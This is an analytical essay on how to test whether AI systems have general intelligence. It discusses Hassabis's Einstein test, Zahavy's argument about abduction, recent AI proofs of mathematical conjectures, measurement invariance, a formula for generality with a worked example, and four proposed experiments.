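**Almost no human would pass.** Thousands of physicists in 1911 had access to the same journals as Einstein, and nearly all of them would have failed Hassabis's test. If passing were necessary for general intelligence, almost no one would have it. Even Einstein took eight years to get from what he called his happiest thought to the finished theory of general relativity. He needed help with the mathematics from his friend Marcel Grossmann, and in 1913 the two came very close to the right equations but rejected them by mistake.

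Hassabis could reply that he wants a sufficient test, and a clean pass would be extraordinary evidence. He also expects more from AGI than from an ordinary person. He told heise that it would need to produce groundbreaking conjectures, as a new Einstein would. That is a legitimate standard for judging whether a machine is valuable, but a poor one for judging whether it is generally intelligent. Easier discoveries would make a fairer test. Students who have not studied algorithms could attempt Zhao and colleagues' problems under the same conditions, which would show whether failing to find Moore's voting algorithm is unusual.

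### Zahavy's argument that language models cannot jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a language model would fail the Einstein test even with perfect data. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes three kinds of reasoning, following the philosopher Charles Peirce. *Induction* finds a general rule in many examples, as when Johannes Kepler worked out the shape of planetary orbits from tables of observations. *Deduction* derives what a rule implies, such as the date of the next eclipse. *Abduction* proposes a new explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but lacks abduction.

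His case rests on how Einstein arrived at general relativity:

1. Induction could not have produced the theory, because the data gave almost no reason to replace Newton's. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's weight is proportional to its resistance to being moved. The only known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have found hardly any to reduce.
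2. Deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction starts from axioms and Einstein needed new ones.
3. Einstein found the equivalence principle by imagining what an observer would experience. In a closed box accelerating through empty space, the floor rushes up to meet anything the observer lets go of, so all objects seem to fall at the same rate, exactly as they do under gravity.
4. Language models process words about falling but have never felt or seen anything fall, so they can't make this jump from experience to axioms.

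Zahavy concedes that a model given Einstein's physical principles could plausibly derive the equations, and might even find the mistake of 1913. He thinks AI will need a *world model* to make the jump, meaning a simulation in which it can act and see what happens. Watching a video of a lift would not be enough, because the system has to be able to cut the cable.

An experiment by the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues supports his caution about induction. According to Zhang, they gave a model the orbits in many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system.

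The argument is less convincing about what could replace induction. A theory can have problems without making bad predictions. Zahavy himself says Einstein was driven by a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly across empty space, and electromagnetism, which spreads through a field. He thinks a model could find this kind of inconsistency by searching the literature. So a model would have had a reason to look for a new theory of gravity, even though Newton's predictions were excellent.

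*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) gives a different account of when a new theory is necessary. It argues that scientists can absorb a small discrepancy by adjusting their assumptions, but that an unbounded contradiction requires new axioms. Classical physics produced such a contradiction by predicting that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. This account fits quantum theory better than general relativity, since the drift in Mercury's orbit was small and a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, could have explained it.

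Vulcan also shows that abduction takes more than one form. The astronomers who proposed the planet were reasoning abductively by Peirce's definition, since they invented a cause for a surprising observation. Language models can propose causes like that. Zahavy doubts that they can change the rules of a theory, which is a narrower and more plausible claim than that they cannot reason abductively at all.

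The step about experience is the weakest. Almost everyone has felt heavier in a rising lift, but only Einstein developed a theory of gravity from it, so the sensation cannot be what set him apart. The relevant facts can also be put into words, as in the description of the box above. A learner that has only read about the box may find it harder to see why those facts matter, but Zahavy reports no experiment showing that it could not. Hla's model failed even though he described the lift to it, so it lacked more than the imagined experience. It was probably too weak to test Zahavy's claim.

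Zahavy accepts that Chollet's puzzles require a form of abduction, because a solver must find the best explanation of a few examples. GPT-6 Astra has since gone further by working out the rules of unfamiliar games from the effects of its own actions. These results count against the claim that language models are generally unable to form new explanations through action, although inventing a theory of gravity is far harder than finding the rules of a small game that somebody designed to be discoverable.

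### New proofs from models that know the literature

Open conjectures in mathematics provide a test that needs no withholding, because their proofs do not exist yet and so cannot be in a model's training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) makes this absence part of the definition of a discovery.

In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. By late July, according to ifanr's *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture in three pages. This conjecture, about half a century old, states that any network in which no single link holds two parts together has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped mathematicians refute the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture by finding a short counterexample.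 That conjecture concerns when a certain kind of algebraic function can be reversed.

Two harder results followed. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how strongly waves can concentrate as they spread. In November another AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that quantum computers achieve their largest speed-ups only on problems with special structure.

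These results avoid most of the objections to the Einstein test. The models had a clear statement of the problem, but so did the human experts who had tried to solve it for years. The models were also as capable as their developers could make them, whereas vintage models are limited by the supply of old text. And since no human had solved the problem, the models aren't being compared with people who succeeded long ago under different conditions.

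The proofs show that a system trained on human knowledge can add to it. Whether they also required new concepts depends on the proof. Zhang reports that Mullainathan called the Erdős result real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of just searching through possibilities. Mullainathan added that the result still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, unlike Einstein's leap. Most human mathematicians also work by combining existing ideas.

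Zahavy can accept these results without giving up his view of physics, because he restricted his proposal about world models to the physical sciences. But he also said that the jump is necessary in every field, including mathematics, where it would start from abstract structures instead of physical experience. A proof that introduces a useful new abstraction is at least a small step of that kind, though it falls short of new axioms.

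Claims are also easier to check in mathematics than they were in early physics. A model that goes beyond its training data will produce falsehoods as well as discoveries, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* finds no clean boundary between the two. In mathematics, a proof can be checked step by step, so a system can make thousands of wrong attempts and keep the one that works. Hla's model had no comparable way to test its remark about pulses. An experiment might have shown that the remark was worth pursuing, but the model could not run one.

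People posed all of these conjectures and had developed the fields in which they made sense. The proofs therefore don't show whether a system without complexity theory would have come up with the question of how much quantum computers can speed up a calculation, or whether it could have built the mathematics needed to state that question precisely. To find out, someone would have to train a model without the field that is as capable as the models that found the proofs, and no one has done that. The models that found the proofs were trained on the literature, and the vintage models, which lack the later knowledge, are much less capable.

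## What a test must hold equal to separate the views

When a vintage model fails to make a discovery, it is hard to tell whether the cause is missing knowledge or lower ability. Comparing a child with a machine is harder, because the two differ in their bodies, memories, priors and experience, and in how they can answer. A test separates the four views only if it holds most of these things equal and varies the one in dispute.

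### What a system can do and what it shows

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics. *Competence* is the knowledge or ability a system has, and *performance* is how it behaves on a test. A fluent speaker who gets lost in a very long sentence still knows the grammar but has run out of working memory.

In one of Firestone's examples, an image-recognition network confidently labels a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle". Part of the apparent difference between the network's vision and a person's came from the answers each was allowed to give. The network had to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it could not answer "some grey stripes". When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar restriction, offering "crossword puzzle" alongside labels such as "bagel" and "starfish", people agreed with the network more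 often than chance.

Examiners can therefore impose a machine's limits on people, as in that experiment. They can also impose human limits on a machine, for example by blurring its images the way an eye does. Or they can adapt the task to each candidate, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and adults with money.

A fair test sometimes confirms a difference between species. Chimpanzees raised in human homes may fail to talk only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, so chimpanzees probably differ from humans in their ability to learn language.

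*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies Firestone's distinction to language models, where it can be hard to decide what counts as an obstacle. The ARC-AGI-3 harness that deleted a model's reasoning after every move was an obstacle if the test was meant to measure how well the model learns a game. But if the question is whether a model can remember a job for six months, the test should measure its tendency to forget. The examiner has to name the ability being tested before deciding what counts as an obstacle, and supporters of different views will name different abilities.

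### Holding machines to a standard people do not meet

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the word *anthropofabulation* for judging animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability. For example, people often undercount a child's experience by saying that the child learns to recognise a toy from one example while a network needs thousands. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes with a toy provides 6,000 to 7,200 views, and the brain may replay them during sleep. Buckner suggests counting the ten minutes as tens of thousands of examples. Adults who can copy an unfamiliar handwritten character after seeing it once also have years of writing practice.

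Buckner is right that one example is too few, but tens of thousands is probably too many. Consecutive views of a toy are nearly identical, and replaying a memory adds no new information about the toy. Chollet's formula counts only relevant information that is new to the learner, so it would give a figure in between.

The choice of human can also set the standard too high, as in the Einstein test, which almost nobody would pass.

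### When a score means the same for people and models

According to Bouchard, GPT-4 scored above 100, the human average, on an IQ test in 2023. Bouchard cites this score to argue against Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI scale, which adapts tests of human abilities. If passing a human test proved that a machine had the abilities we infer in a person who passes, GPT-4 would already have been an AGI. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* gives a similar example from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Its author once expected that human-level scores on the exam would mean AGI, but models came to do very well on it while remaining mediocre at many other tasks.

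For a score to mean the same thing in two populations, the test needs *measurement invariance*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, F is the distribution of scores, ξ is the trait the test should measure, y is a particular level of that trait, and g is a group. The equation means candidates with the same level of the trait must have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. A mathematics test in difficult English breaks this condition, because people who are still learning English will score lower than equally good mathematicians who speak it fluently.

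Sühr and colleagues checked one item from a personality questionnaire, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in answers among 470 people, but only about 6% over 100 runs of GPT-4. *GYROval* (2026) describes a larger comparison by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Response bias, such as a tendency to agree with both a statement and its opposite, explained 81% to 90% of the variation in models' answers but only 9% to 16% in people's.

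These results are good reasons to distrust personality scores for models, but they matter less for tests of ability, because a tendency to agree does not help a model solve an equation. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) is more relevant to those tests. It compared how difficult the same questions were for models in English and in other languages. On average, 48% of the questions in a mathematics benchmark and 32% of those in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, shifted significantly in difficulty. If translation can change a test this much for models, a test designed for people may well measure something different in a model.

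But strict invariance may be too much to demand. *GYROval* notes that questionnaires often fail it across human populations, and that researchers disagree about whether to require it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that a poor fit may reflect the test's format. When researchers inferred models' values from free writing instead of fixed answers, they largely recovered the pattern found in people.

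The best reply to Bouchard is that a broad battery tests each ability separately, so it needs much less inference than an IQ test. An IQ test samples a few abilities, and the examiner infers others because abilities tend to correlate in people. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a low total despite its above-average IQ score, so they did not treat such a score as proof of AGI. Bouchard's objection still applies within each domain, where a limited set of tasks has to represent a whole ability.

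Researchers can also check whether abilities correlate across models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a single factor explained 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of people. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found about 66% among 591 models, though they interpreted the factor as achievement rather than intelligence. A model's score on one benchmark therefore helps predict its scores on others.

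But the correlation could also arise because newer models tend to be better at everything, or because developers train models on overlapping text. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer's factor fell from 92% to 64% when models trained for long reasoning arrived, although that group contained only four models. A common factor also can't reveal a weakness that all models share. If every model scored zero on a test of remembering yesterday's conversation, those scores would not correlate with anything.

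### A measure of generality for one system

A general factor describes a population, which may still include extreme specialists. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure that applies to a single person, animal or machine. It separates *capability*, the level of difficulty a system can reach, from *generality*, how consistently it solves tasks up to that level. A simple assistant that handles every easy request and nothing harder is general but not very capable, while a chess program that can do nothing else may be highly capable but not general.

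Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the system solves. The measure is then:

- capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh
- spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh
- generality: 1/S

A system that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it has zero spread and infinite generality. Solving hard tasks while failing easy ones increases M, and therefore the spread.

Suppose a test has 40 tasks, ten at each of four levels of difficulty. Half the tasks at each level involve numbers and half involve words. System A is fairly good at both kinds, while system B solves every number task and no word task.

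| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (difficulty 0–1) | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Level 2 (1–2) | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Level 3 (2–3) | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Level 4 (3–4) | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Total | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Capability | 2 | 2 |
| M | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Spread | 0.63 | 2.0 |
| Generality | 1.6 | 0.5 |

M is the sum of the share solved at each level multiplied by that level's midpoint. For A, this is 1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 2.2. The two systems have the same total score, but A is about three times as general. B's specialisation shows even though the calculation does not use the division into numbers and words, because B fails easy tasks while solving much harder ones.

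Hernández-Orallo and colleagues studied performance on letter series, in which the solver has to continue a sequence such as *a, c, e, g*. Two programs that look for arithmetic patterns did very well overall but were less general than most of the 48 people tested. The programs solved some difficult series that suited their method but failed simpler series of other kinds.

The result depends heavily on the scale of difficulty. Suppose an examiner rated all the number tasks easier than all the word tasks, so that the number tasks filled levels 1 and 2. System B would now solve everything up to level 2 and nothing above it, so its spread would fall to zero. If A had solved equal numbers of both kinds at each of the old levels, and each kind kept its old order, A's spread would rise to about 1.5. A scale based on what people find hard could make a machine look less general than another scale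 would. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to derive difficulty from the task itself, for example from the resources needed to solve it, but someone still has to choose the scale.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) build on this measure in *On the Measure of a Model* to argue that researchers should test generality directly and stop trying to measure intelligence. They point out that an average score can't distinguish a system that fails only trivial tasks from one that fails only the hardest.

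The measure suits the outcome view because it doesn't depend on how a system gained its skills. It could also suit the acquisition view if the tasks required learning something new and their difficulty depended partly on how much help the learner received. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues left that extension for later research.

### What a test can require

Examiners can combine six criteria. Each admits some systems and excludes others:

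| Criterion | Example of what it admits | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty: the task differs from anything in training | A model that works out an unfamiliar game | A program written for one kind of IQ question |
| Breadth: the tasks cover many fields | An educated adult | AlphaZero, which needs a new network for each game |
| Sample efficiency: the learner gets little experience | A person learning a new video game | AlphaStar, with its 60,000 years of practice |
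| Counted priors: relevant prior knowledge lowers the score | A network trained on a single puzzle | A system that starts with most of the solution |
| Independence from human guidance | AlphaZero, learning strategy without human games | Language models and almost all educated adults |
| Retention: learning lasts for months | An employee who gets better at a job | A patient with anterograde amnesia |

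Under the acquisition view, a test needs novel tasks, a measure of sample efficiency and some account of the system's priors. Under the outcome view, it needs a broad range of tasks, and novelty serves mainly to guard against memorised answers. The raw-experience view also requires the system to learn independently of human guidance. This can reasonably mean learning among people who already speak, but without a store of human text.

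Anyone testing breadth must also decide how much weight to give each subject. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average counts law almost six times as heavily. To control for priors, they suggest giving models the same training data, or extra training on the test task, before comparing them, but no one can equalise a person's past in this way.

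### Four experiments

In the first experiment, examiners give people and machines the same tools and a broad set of freshly worded tasks that require existing skills. In the second, all candidates get the same amount of experience with new tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a small version of the second experiment.

In the third test, people and models do the same unfamiliar job for six months. Both may keep notes, and examiners regularly test what they have learned and whether they have kept their earlier skills. In the fourth, an agent with random initial parameters receives about as much sight and sound as a young child. It can act on its surroundings, and the people around it talk to it and to each other.

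The table shows what each view's supporters could reasonably conclude. In the last column, "word" means the supporters could agree on everything the system can do and disagree only about whether to call it general. "Fact" means the result would settle or help settle a question about what such systems can do.

| Experiment and result | Acquisition view | Raw-experience view | Outcome view | Specialisation view | Difference |
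|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing skills: success | Skilled, but learning is untested | Skilled, perhaps only because of human text | General | Good at human tasks, but not general | Word |
| Existing skills: failure | Unskilled, but may learn quickly | Unskilled, but may build the skills later | Not general yet | Less skilled than people in this range | Word |
| New tasks: success | General within the range tested | Learns well from a start that people supplied | Has another important ability | Adaptable within the range tested | Word, if the tasks really were new |
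| New tasks: failure | Not general in this range | Has not shown general learning | Has a serious gap | Adapts poorly in this range | Mostly word |
| Months of work: success | Strong evidence of generality | Learns from experience, but with a supplied start | General if its other abilities are as broad | Adapts well to a human job | Fact: this method can support lasting learning |
| Months of work: failure | Not general if learning must last | Has not shown general learning | Lacks an ability that many jobs need | Adapts poorly or only briefly | Fact: this method was not enough. Word: whether learning must last |
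| Child-sized experience: success | Very efficient, if it also learns other things | Strong evidence of generality | General only if its abilities become broad | Well adapted to human surroundings | Fact: this start is enough for language |
| Child-sized experience: failure | Less efficient than a child, or has weaker priors | This system has not shown generality | Says little about systems trained differently | May lack a child's specialised priors | Fact: this design was not enough |

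Asking people to predict the results beforehand would show whether they disagree about the facts or about what counts as general. Chollet and Chen could expect a model to get the same score in the first experiment and still disagree about whether it was general. In the third experiment, Byrnes would expect a model with fixed parameters to fall behind as the months passed, while someone who thinks context and notes are enough would expect it to keep up. That disagreement is factual, so the experiment could show that one of them is wrong.

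A failure in the fourth experiment would be hard to interpret, because the agent might lack suitable priors, enough computing power or a good enough body. Researchers would need to repeat it, changing one thing at a time. For example, a second agent could receive a recording of everything the first saw and heard but be unable to act. If only the first learned to talk, acting or getting replies would have made the difference. Two other agents could differ only in whether they started with core knowledge of objects and people.

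Buckner warns against using adjectives such as "real" or "genuine" to hide a choice of words. He cites critics who say a machine does not really learn unless it can justify what it has learned with formal definitions and proofs, a standard by which children do not really learn to walk. Someone who says a model has broad abilities but no "genuine" general intelligence should name a task on which the missing ingredient would make a difference.

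Part of the dispute over the word could still become a factual question. People want to know whether a system is general largely to predict how it will cope with work that nobody has tested it on. Researchers could measure models' existing skills and how fast they learn, then see which better predicts success in a job introduced a year later. Dhar and colleagues found that users comparing models head-to-head did not necessarily prefer the one with the higher score on Chollet's puzzles. That is only weak evidence against tests of learning, because users mostly judge single answers and seldom see how well a model copes with an unfamiliar job.
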